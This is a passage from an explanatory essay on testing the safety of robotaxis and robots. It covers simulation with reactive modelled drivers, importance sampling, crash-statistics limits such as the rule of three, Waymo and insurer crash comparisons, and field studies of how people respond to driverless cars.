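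Volunteers differ from the public as well. In Guangzhou, 31 of the 33 participants were under 35, and all had normal mobility. A frail pedestrian who crosses slowly might gain much less confidence in 20 minutes, or might come to depend more than anyone else on the cars waiting. Filming passers-by avoids this bias, but researchers then can't easily tell how often someone has encountered the car before.

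A longer version of the Guangzhou experiment would deal with several of these problems. Researchers could film the same 33 residents on their usual crossings once a month for a year, without telling them how often to cross, and film another 33 on a similar road without robotaxis. If one resident in ten picked up a new habit, there would be a 97% chance that the first group included at least one of them, but the chance would be only 28% if one in a hundred did. Even a common habit would take time to form, and the robotaxis would have been on the street for a year by then.

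## Simulation and scenario tests: can modelled people stand in for real ones?

A simulator can run millions of encounters in much less time than a year of filming residents, with nobody at risk. But its simulated people behave only as their makers programmed them to, or as they learned to from recordings.

### From a described event to a test

A scenario test starts from a description of events, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked car. Engineers get scenarios from hazard lists, recordings of ordinary traffic and crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), for example, generates scenarios from real crashes and checks whether the simulated drivers go through the same stages as real drivers, from forming an intention to noticing the risk and reacting in an emergency. Engineers then turn each description into numbers they can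 vary, such as how far away the car is and how fast the child walks.

On a closed track, dummies take the place of people. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, describe tests at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. They mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on motorised platforms so low that a real car can drive over them. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 avoided a collision in all ten tests, five with a car turning left across its path and five with a child crossing away from a crosswalk. Ten tests can't establish much, since a car that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all ten about one time in 18.

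Software tests are cheaper, but a simulator has to imitate much more than people. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simulator creates false confidence if it is easier than reality and raises false alarms if it has flaws of its own. *RECAST* (2026) found that the same driving software got different results depending on how the simulator drew the other cars.

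Researchers have studied simulated people less than simulated sensors. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 84 dealt only with sensing and 15 only with the behaviour of other road users. Just one tested whether people behave alike in virtual and real settings, by comparing drivers in virtual reality with drivers in a real vehicle.

### A cut-in with two verdicts

The simplest way to fill a simulator with people is to replay recorded traffic. The car under test moves freely, and everyone else repeats what they did in the recording. This is realistic until the car does something the recorded car didn't do.

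Suppose the recorded car stayed in the right-hand lane at 15 metres a second while another car came up in the left-hand lane at 20. The software under test instead moves the car left, 15 metres ahead of the other car, without changing speed. In the replay, the other car carries on at 20 metres a second and hits it after 3 seconds, so the software fails.

A reactive model replaces the recording with software that controls the other car and responds to what happens. If the modelled driver starts braking after one second, 10 metres remain, and gentle braking of 1.25 metres per second squared is enough to match speeds, so the software being tested passes. This result is more plausible than the replay's, but it depends on the modelled driver's attention. Even a driver who brakes at 8 metres per second squared has to start within about 2.7 seconds, so someone who looked at a phone for 3 seconds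 would crash, as in the replay.

Replay can also hide a danger. If the delivery robot's makers inserted it into a recording of the narrow pavement made before the robot arrived, the recorded wheelchair user would drive straight into it. The test would show a collision that is unlikely to happen and miss the wheelchair user's detour into the road.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 scenes in which an automated car departs from the recording by turning another way, changing its position on the road or travelling at a different speed. Replaying the other cars' recorded movements produced a collision in 83% of them. The scenes were chosen to include a conflict that the other drivers could reasonably avoid, so replay misleads less often in ordinary testing. With the best learned driver models, the number of other cars at fault in a collision with the automated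 car fell from 0.98 per scene to 0.14.

Those models had learned from recordings, and how closely they matched a recording was a poor guide to how well they reacted. Three of them produced about 0.01 such collisions per scene when they controlled the automated car as well as the traffic, so its next moves were available to them. When they controlled only the traffic, the figure rose to about 0.14. An older model strayed about three times as far from the recorded paths but did almost as well as those three when it had to react to the car.

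This is probably because a model can learn which movements usually occur together without learning what causes them. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) makes this criticism of models that forecast the movements of several road users together. Their forecasts can match recorded traffic closely but don't reflect how people would respond if the automated car acted differently.

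It's also hard to check a simulated reaction, because no recording shows how people would respond to a manoeuvre that never took place. *ReactDrive* (2026) therefore relies on human judges, who compared pairs of simulated clips and chose the more plausible response. But a plausible response isn't necessarily the one a real driver would have made. Zhang and colleagues count fewer collisions as better, although real drivers sometimes hit a car that pulls in front of them.

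Many simulators still use simple rules instead of learned models. The best-known rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, adjusts a car's speed according to the car ahead. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that traffic following this rule was less varied than recorded traffic and reacted late in complicated situations. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports that Hagedorn and colleagues found in 2025 that driving software looked better in such traffic than in learned traffic, and that the type of traffic changed which software ranked highest. A company that compares versions of its software among unrealistic drivers could therefore pick the wrong one.

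### A driving test for software

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that outside testers could apply to any automated car without knowing how its software works. The paper defines behavioural safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from how the car responds to and interacts with surrounding traffic. A behaviourally safe car avoids dangers that others create and doesn't create new ones by lingering in a blind spot or braking so hard that the car behind hits it. The definition assumes that every component works, so the method looks for design mismatch.

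The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a human driving test. Each cut-in case consists of two numbers, the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move over. Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and compared how hard the automated car would have to brake with how hard human drivers braked. They left out cases that needed almost no braking and cases beyond anything the human drivers managed, then chose 36 from the rest, favouring the harder ones. The car drives each case three times and fails if it collides even once.

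The other driver in this test is scripted to hold the same speed after starting to cut in, whatever the automated car does. This makes the test easier to run on a track. The testers can't try every distance and speed, so they assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones.

They applied the test in simulation to Autoware Universe, free software meant for Level 4 cars. It passed 6 of the 14 competencies. Liu and colleagues give the share of tests that ended in a collision, which varied enormously:

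| Situation | Tests with a collision |
|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 0% |
| A person crosses at a crosswalk | 0% |
| The automated car turns left across traffic | 3% |
| An oncoming car strays into the lane | 71% |
| A person crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% |

The software hit none of the people who crossed where they were supposed to, but most of those who didn't. This would be a serious weakness on any street, and it would be worse if people stepped out more often, as the crossing game predicts.

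The software also didn't always drive well in the tests it passed. It overreacted in 81% of the cut-in tests, and on a busy road a driver behind might not have stopped in time.

### Making rare events common

The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues built a simulated copy of the Mcity roads and filled it with modelled drivers who make mistakes. At each moment, a driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The team adjusted the chances of different errors until the mix of crashes resembled the real mix.

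Crashes are so rare that even a fast simulator would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Testers can avoid this with importance sampling, making dangerous situations more common and then giving each one less weight to compensate. At each moment, the simulator identifies the nearby vehicle whose possible actions pose the greatest danger, based on how likely a human driver is to take each action and how likely that action is to cause a crash. It makes that vehicle's dangerous actions more likely and lets the others behave naturally.

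To undo the exaggeration, the testers calculate

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where n is the number of runs, and cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The natural frequency of situation xᵢ is p(xᵢ), and its frequency in the test is q(xᵢ).

Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 is a sharp cut-in, that the car crashes in 2% of sharp cut-ins, and that it never crashes otherwise. Its true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.02, or 2 per million encounters. If the testers simulate 10,000 encounters with sharp cut-ins at their natural frequency, they can expect one sharp cut-in and have a 98% chance of seeing no crash.

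Now the testers make half of the 10,000 encounters sharp cut-ins. The car crashes in about 100 of those 5,000. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, so the weighted total is 0.02. Dividing by 10,000 gives 2 per million, the right answer. With 100 crashes, the statistical margin of error is about 20% either way. The testers would have needed 50 million ordinary encounters to see that many crashes.

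Using this method, Liu and colleagues ran Autoware Universe for about 3,500 laps and estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate they give for human drivers. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier paper on the same software, put the ratio at about 2,000. Its estimated crash rate for the software was 38% higher, but more of the difference comes from its lower human rate, 1.86 crashes per million miles compared with 3.00 in the later paper. The human figure in such a ratio therefore needs as much scrutiny as the simulated one.

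The laps also revealed specific faults, although the team had used no prior knowledge of the software to look for them. When another car edged into a small roundabout at one particular relative position, the software replanned its path and got stuck. The developers fixed this after the team reported it. The car also stopped in a junction on a green light because it expected a driver facing a red light to keep going. The developers list this as a known limitation in the software's manual. The roundabout fault also weakens the assumption behind the competency test, because a car could pass with the other vehicle slightly further away and still get stuck when it was at that one position.

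Liu and colleagues gave the software the true position of every object, so it couldn't fail to see anyone. This is a large omission from the results. They also drove a real car running the software around the empty track, but the traffic was virtual and the software again had perfect information about it. The car had crashes like those in the simulation, including one with a virtual driver who ran a red light. This supports the simulation of the car's decisions and movements, but because the other drivers were virtual, it is no evidence about real ones.

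### A behaviour that the model leaves out

Importance sampling gives the right answer only if the natural frequencies are right. Suppose some pedestrians have learned that the car in the earlier example, with 2 crashes per million encounters, always stops. If somebody steps out too close in one encounter in 20,000, and the car hits one in ten of these people, that adds 5 crashes per million, for a true rate of about 7 per million.

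If the model of pedestrians was built from recordings made before the cars arrived, it may contain nobody who does this. Then p and q are both zero, the simulator never produces the situation, and the estimate stays at 2 per million. Running the simulator for a million encounters instead of 10,000 shrinks the margin of error from 20% to 2%, so the testers become much more certain of a figure that is less than a third of the true one.

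A hazard analyst might think of the missing behaviour, and the testers could then stage it in a quarter of their runs and see the car hit people. But if p is still zero, each of those crashes has a weight of zero and the estimate doesn't change. The testers have to supply a value for p, which they can't get from the simulator. If they guess one encounter in 200,000, the behaviour adds 0.5 crashes per million instead of 5.

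The staged runs would still be useful because they show that the car hits one in ten of the people who step out too close, which engineers can work on. Simulation is much better at showing what a car will do if somebody behaves in a certain way than at showing how many people will behave that way. p may also rise over time, as it did with the schoolchildren and the delivery robot.

### Matching real crash rates

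One way to check modelled drivers is to see whether they crash as often as real ones. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, traffic made up only of modelled human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash records from 2016 to 2021. The team had tuned the drivers' errors to crash data, so the close match shows that the tuning worked but does not show that the model can predict crashes.

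*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates traffic without tuning the simulation to crashes. It measures how far drivers' acceleration departs from a model's predictions, then simulates traffic with departures of the same sizes. The result depends on how it describes the largest departures. The usual bell curve fits everyday driving but understates the frequency of extreme actions, on average by a factor of more than ten thousand. Simulated drivers who followed it had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, whereas the real rate of about 2 per million miles would have produced about 71.

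Chen and colleagues then used a curve that falls more slowly. The simulated rate became 3.1 crashes per million miles, which didn't differ significantly from the real one. For automated cars, the slower curve gave 1.3 per million, compared with reported rates of 0.6 to 1.0. This is better evidence than a match produced by tuning, because the crash rate came from ordinary driving data. But judging by the reported significance test, the 3.1 is based on only a handful of crashes, so the true rate for the simulated drivers could easily be half or twice that. The real rates were also already on record. A harder test would be to publish a predicted crash rate before a robotaxi service opened and compare it with the crashes that followed.

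A simulation can also produce the right number of crashes even though its modelled drivers behave unrealistically. Modelled drivers who brake too late but leave too much room might crash as often as real drivers do. An automated car that pulls into those gaps would look safer than it is.

### People near an automated car

The Michigan crash records describe people driving among other people, so a model that fits them may stop fitting once some of the cars drive themselves. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) reviews research in which drivers behaved differently around automated cars, in one case only when they could recognise the car as automated. This change is at least the start of behavioural adaptation, and the Intelligent Driver Model failed to capture it.

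Some research found that automated cars made traffic steadier and lowered the risk of crashes. So a simulator that leaves out how people adapt could either overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Waymo's annual contest for simulated road users wouldn't reveal this problem. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that the score combines how the road users move, how they interact and whether they stay on the road. One strong entry, listed in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), scored 0.92 for staying on the road and 0.49 for movement. These scores suggest that keeping simulated people on the road is easier than making them move like real ones, though they aren't percentages of correct behaviour. Each simulation also lasts eight seconds, which is long enough for a driver to brake but too short for one to form a habit.

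Researchers could add adaptation to the models by studying how people drive among automated vehicles in a driving simulator. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) recommends using numbers from such experiments mainly for comparisons, such as between following an automated truck and following a car. The absolute distances people keep may differ on a real road. A maker could then say with some confidence that drivers follow one design more closely than another, but not how many rear-end collisions to expect.

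### Correcting a simulator with real encounters

Makers can also measure a simulator's errors and allow for them. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) run some drives both on the road and in simulation. They start with the average result of the real drives. If those drives were easier in simulation than the thousands of others simulated, they adjust the average to correct for the easy sample.

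The benefit depends on how strongly the simulated and real results correlate. With 100 paired drives, 10,000 further simulated ones and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the estimate falls by about 80%, making it as precise as an estimate from about 500 real drives alone. If there is no correlation, the simulator doesn't improve the estimate. The method suits quantities that vary on every drive, such as how close the car comes to a collision. It would do little for crashes, because 100 drives would probably include none, and Luo and colleagues say that rare extremes are not their focus.

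The method also reduced the uncertainty for a four-legged robot, but the task was walking, which depends on the robot's legs and the floor. There is much less evidence on how well anyone can simulate a person who shares a kitchen or pavement with a robot. A driver has a lane, a speed limit and a limited choice of movements, whereas a four-year-old may hug the robot's leg. Makers of a delivery robot also can't start with recordings of people meeting it, as car makers can with ordinary traffic. They would first have to film real wheelchair users meeting the robot on real pavements, and again some months later.

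## Trial operation and crash counts: what miles can prove

Unlike a simulator, a trial on real streets includes real people who act as they choose. It also puts them at risk, so companies usually start with a safety driver in the car and remove the driver later.

### With a safety driver and without

In a supervised trial, companies mainly count interventions, the moments when the safety driver takes over. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, describes how engineers then work out what the car would have done if left alone, and whether it would have crashed.

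The count depends on the driver as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over when the car would have coped, and any driver misses some errors. The driver's presence can also affect how bystanders behave. A pedestrian who sees somebody at the wheel has no reason to treat the car as driverless, so a supervised trial is unlikely to reveal the boldness that the crossing game predicts.

Once the safety driver is gone, bystanders encounter the product as it will be, and any crashes result from how the car and its remote assistants perform. But crashes are rare. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a driver. Human drivers in four of its cities have about four per million miles, according to figures in Smart Cities Dive. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have a nearly one in four chance of two or fewer such collisions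 in a million miles, so this record is weak evidence that Waymo's cars were safer.

### The rule of three

Deaths are much rarer still, and a trial may well include none. Suppose that the chance of a death in any one mile is F. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᶠ when F is small. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time. That happens when nF is about 3, so

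95% upper limit on the rate ≈ 3/n

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives Kalra and Paddock's best-known figure, about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

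By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver, almost exactly the RAND distance, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) reports that a Waymo robotaxi was involved in a fatal collision. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

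Even then, the company would have shown only that its cars are no worse than the average driver of 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would need 11 billion miles to have a four in five chance of showing a death rate 20% lower. Larger improvements take fewer miles to prove. If the true death rate were 80% lower, about 580 million miles would probably be enough, and a big fleet could now drive that far in a few years.

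### Each update starts a new count

The rule of three assumes that the car stays the same over all the miles counted. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. Each version covers 30 million miles, and if nobody dies, the upper limit on its death rate is 10 per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. The company can add the miles from earlier versions only by assuming that the updates changed nothing important. That may be reasonable after a small map correction, but it is harder to defend after engineers retrain the software, because retraining can change behaviour they weren't working on.

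Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. It says that splitting them would make the comparison less precise, and that recent versions account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown. But pooling makes a recent decline in safety slower to detect. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes over the latest tenth of the miles, Waymo's 82% reduction would fall only to about 80%.

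Counting crashes separately for each version works better for common harms than for rare ones. At its present rate, Waymo has about 20 injury crashes in 30 million miles, so a doubling of that rate would probably be obvious before the next update, though by then the public would have suffered about 20 extra crashes.

### Estimating what has not happened yet

Interventions can also help a company estimate how many of its future problems will be new to it. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers. The company sorts its interventions into kinds and counts the kinds that have occurred exactly once:

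chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / all events

Suppose safety drivers have intervened 1,000 times, and 40 kinds of problem, such as a mattress lying in the road, have come up only once. The estimated chance that the next intervention will involve a new kind of problem is then 40/1,000, or 4%. This works because an intervention picked at random from the 1,000 has a 4% chance of being unlike any of the other 999. The next intervention is in nearly the same position, except that it is compared with 1,000 others instead of 999.

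The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts situations. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied the same reasoning to recordings from wearable motion sensors. Splitting 14 activities into 78 by sensor tilt and intensity of movement sharply raised the estimated share of situations with too little data. A robotaxi company could similarly lower its 4% by putting all pedestrians in one category. The estimate also covers only what somebody recorded as an event, so it would leave out the wheelchair user's detour.

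A team that recalculates after every intervention and stops testing as soon as the figure looks low enough will often stop when the figure is low only by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit that stays valid however often the team checks. They tried it on records of AI programs that write code, but the mathematics would apply to cars if each event were an independent draw from a fixed mix of situations.

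A new city or road type changes the mix of interventions. Suppose that a fifth of the interventions in a new city arise in conditions the first city never had, such as snow or trams, and that half of those are of a new kind. If the rest still have a 4% chance of being new, the chance that an intervention is of a new kind is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 13%. Li and colleagues can correct for a known difference between testing and later use, but the company doesn't know the 50% figure until it has driven in the new city.

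Behavioural adaptation changes the mix of situations even if the company keeps operating in the same place. If the mix were fixed, the chance of meeting something new could only fall as testing continued, but a new habit, such as the schoolchildren's game with the delivery robot, can raise it again.

The remaining problems may also be too numerous to fix one by one, a possibility that *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises. If there were 10,000 different dangers, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a car would encounter one about every 10,000 miles. A million-mile trial would then reveal about 100 of them, nearly all different. Fixing all of those would reduce the total danger by only 1%.

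### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's own researchers compare its crashes with those of human drivers and publish the underlying data. Over the 271 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had, or about 180 instead of just over 1,000. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, instead of 58.

The first number in each pair comes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Waymo calculates the second from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are never reported to the police.

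Without that last correction, the reduction would still be roughly 75%. Waymo also finds 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated, a figure that involves no correction.

A less obvious mistake is to compare a fleet's record with the number of crashes instead of the number of vehicles in them. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. A fleet's record includes every one of its vehicles that crashes, so the right comparison is with the 10.5 million. Using the 5.9 million would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

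The human crash rate also varies much more from city to city than Waymo's. Waymo's cars had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, depending on the city, while the human rate ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A large reduction in one city may therefore have more to do with its human drivers than with the robotaxis.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made a separate comparison for 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies report many incidents that no ordinary driver would, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.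 They kept 22% of the crashes, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles in that period.

Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. With only 64 crashes, random variation means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to keep adds uncertainty, but not enough to reverse the finding. If they should have kept 50% more Waymo crashes, the reduction would still be 53%.

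The city results agree less well with Waymo's:

| City | Injury crashes, through June 2026 (Waymo) | Police-reportable crashes, 2021 to 2024 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

Austin had few miles in the insurers' study, so its figure means little. San Francisco's figure is harder to explain. The two columns cover different years and kinds of crash, and one possible explanation, which neither study tests, is that San Franciscans are especially unlikely to report minor damage. IIHS notes that about half of all crashes go unreported. It compared the crashes that Waymo's cars should have reported with those that people did report, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. If San Franciscans do report less minor damage, this effect would be largest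 there, though it would matter less for injuries.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS figures, warns that people can't keep reading crash descriptions by hand as fleets grow. Teoh has also asked NHTSA to record injuries on the scale police use, which would make part of that work unnecessary.

### What remains in dispute

The insurers found that Waymo's vehicles had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The two studies are not fully independent, because both rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that companies write. Still, for injury crashes on those streets, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) now looks too cautious in answering that we don't know. It appeared in January 2026, before the insurers' study.

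Zipper's answer still holds for deaths, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare them separately. It also holds for most other companies, because a crash rate can't be calculated without mileage, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

Outsiders who try to fill that gap can go badly wrong. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* cites an estimate by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis crash once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says people do. The estimate is based on about 800,000 miles, or about 14 crashes. If only 22% of them were worth reporting to the police, as in the insurers' sample, there would be one such crash every 260,000 miles or so, close to the human rate in the insurers' four cities. Tesla's share could easily be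 higher, because in 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents. With only 14 crashes and no descriptions of them, no one can tell whether Tesla's cars are worse than human drivers.

Another dispute is over which human drivers to compare with. Waymo uses everyone on the road, including people who are drunk or looking at a phone. China's new standard instead uses a competent and attentive driver as its benchmark. We can't calculate the crash rate of such drivers directly because nobody knows how many miles they travel. If they had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 64%. The age of the cars seems to matter less. In an insurance study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models.

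Waymo's defenders also point to who was at fault in its crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. This is good evidence about how the software drives, but a blameless car can still help cause a crash by doing something people don't expect.

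### Harm that crash counts leave out

Rear-end collisions are the obvious place to look for that kind of harm, since cars with antilock brakes suffered more of them on wet roads. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. There is therefore no sign of an overall increase, but the reduction is much smaller than the 91% drop in Waymo's cars hitting others from behind. A total can also hide harm to a small group. In 2024, NHTSA began investigating the robotaxi company Zoox after two reports of its vehicles braking suddenly and being hit by motorcycles (The Washington Times, 2024).

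Waymo's crash counts leave out collisions in which nothing touched its car, even if somebody alleges that the car contributed. Police records also leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so the rule keeps the comparison fair. But if a van hit the wheelchair user during the detour, the same rule would leave that collision out of the delivery robot's crash count.

A car can also cause harm without a collision. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays rarely appear in the federal data, because the regulator asks companies to report crashes. The same is true when a robotaxi illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child.

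Even when the data include a crash, the count may not show why it happened. In a lawsuit reported by Futurism, a cyclist says that a Waymo stopped illegally in a bike lane and failed to warn its passenger that she was coming, and that the opening door threw her into a second Waymo. The passengers said it was their first ride. Removing the driver can mean that nobody watches for cyclists while passengers get out, and a table of crashes per mile doesn't show whether that contributed to a crash.

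Test drivers get hurt too. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, mostly from sudden braking and swerving. The figures come from workplace safety records that the news site TechCrunch obtained. One test driver missed 175 days of work after a Waymo braked hard for children in its path. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes another who missed more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason.

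Braking for the children may well have been right. But a crash count leaves out the person injured by braking that avoids a collision, so it makes a design that brakes too readily look safer than it is. The simulated software that overreacted to most cut-ins without hitting anyone had the same flaw. Nobody has published the test drivers' hours or miles, so we can't calculate a rate from the 24 injuries. A passenger hurt by the same braking would probably be missing from the crash figures too.

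### Delivery robots and home robots

Despite these gaps, robotaxis have by far the best public safety data of any autonomous product. The federal reports cover only vehicles on the road, and no maker of delivery or home robots appears to publish exposure and injury figures that outsiders could check.

Miles would be a poor measure for these products anyway. A delivery robot can travel a mile along an empty pavement or meet 50 people in a hundred metres. Its makers should therefore count encounters with people, and separately record those with wheelchair users, blind people and children. For a home robot, the useful figure is the time it spends within reach of a person.

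There is also no human data to compare with. Police record car crashes, but nobody counts how often a courier on foot blocks a wheelchair, or how often parents spill hot oil when carrying a pan past a child.

The rule of three still applies. Suppose a company puts robots in 1,000 homes for a year and nobody is seriously injured. The upper limit is then 3 serious injuries per 1,000 homes a year, so the trial can't rule out 3,000 serious injuries a year once a million homes have the robot. If only 150 of the trial homes had a small child, the upper limit for such homes is 1 serious injury per 50 homes a year.

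## What observers see when products and people share public space and homes

Crash reports and intervention logs contain only the kinds of event that somebody decided to record. Researchers can learn about other kinds by going where people already live with a product and watching or asking them. This way they don't have to guess what people will do, though they usually can't tell how often people do it.

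### People who meet robotaxis every week

Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed 52 residents of American cities where driverless cars were operating. A recruitment agency found 43 of them, and the other nine came through a Reddit forum about self-driving cars. Of the 34 who said how often they encountered the cars on foot, 26 encountered them at least once a week, which gave them far more experience than the 20 minutes in the Guangzhou experiment.

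| Response that participants described | Participants, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Being more cautious or hesitant | 19 |
| Waiting for the car to pass | 17 |
| Slowing down to keep a greater distance | 15 |
| Avoiding, criticising, protesting against or attacking the cars | 14 |
| Speeding up to overtake | 10 |
| Cutting the car off, slowing it down or stepping out in front of it | 10 |

The crossing game predicts that people will be bold around the cars. Ten participants described cutting in or stepping out, which shows that the exploitation the theory predicts does happen on real streets. Nearly twice as many described caution, perhaps partly because 20 participants were unsure whether the cars had detected them.

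The table can't show which response is more common. Participants answered open questions, and Nordhoff and colleagues counted how many mentioned each behaviour, which could include behaviour they had seen in other people. The ten exclude anyone who steps out in front of robotaxis but didn't think to mention it. People are probably also more willing to tell a researcher about their caution than about their recklessness.

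The interviews give clearer evidence on whether pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves, a doubt Millard-Ball raised about his own model. Fifty of the 52 interviewees said they recognised the cars by their sensors, and only seven described confusing them with other vehicles.

### Movements that other people read

Drivers negotiate with each other largely through how they move their cars. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes how they combine movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. A driver who creeps forward at a junction is asking to go next, and one who slows early is offering to wait.

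Brown and two colleagues studied how automated cars share the road with people, using 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, mostly by enthusiasts filming from the back seat. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one clip in which a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street. The car slows, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them anyway for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car starts too, and they jump back onto the pavement while the person in the back shouts an apology.

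The family waved the car on, but it did not respond, and they then took its long stop as an offer to let them cross. A scripted test with a dummy that crosses at a fixed speed would not include a wave or a long stop, so the car could pass the test and still behave this way.

The same thing happens between vehicles. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes automated cars at American four-way junctions, where drivers go roughly in order of arrival. The car stops, takes a long time to decide, then sets off at the same moment as another driver and stops again, so other drivers can't tell whether it is going. His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who has filmed automated shuttle buses while riding in them, points out that people have no "time-out mode" when interacting, so they interpret even a stop as a signal.

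In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) found similar trouble in six hours of video of cleaning robots at a large European airport. A robot's sudden stop could make the people around it stop as well, unsure whether to go first. These robots are much slower than cars and do a different job, so the problem more likely comes from many designers assuming that a stop doesn't affect the people nearby than from a quirk of one company's software.

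Some apparent bullying may come from the same confusion. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (Deng et al., 2026) reports users saying that another vehicle may cut in while the robotaxi hesitates, leaving it unable to move. The driver who cuts in could be exploiting the hesitation, or could believe the robotaxi is letting them through. A clearer signal from the robotaxi would help a driver who misread it, but a driver exploiting the hesitation already understands the situation, so that case needs a different remedy.

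These researchers search their footage for moments when something goes wrong, which is the right way to study how a misunderstanding unfolds second by second. But because the 70 videos were chosen this way, nobody can work out from them how often automated cars pass through junctions without trouble.

### Passengers who don't wake up

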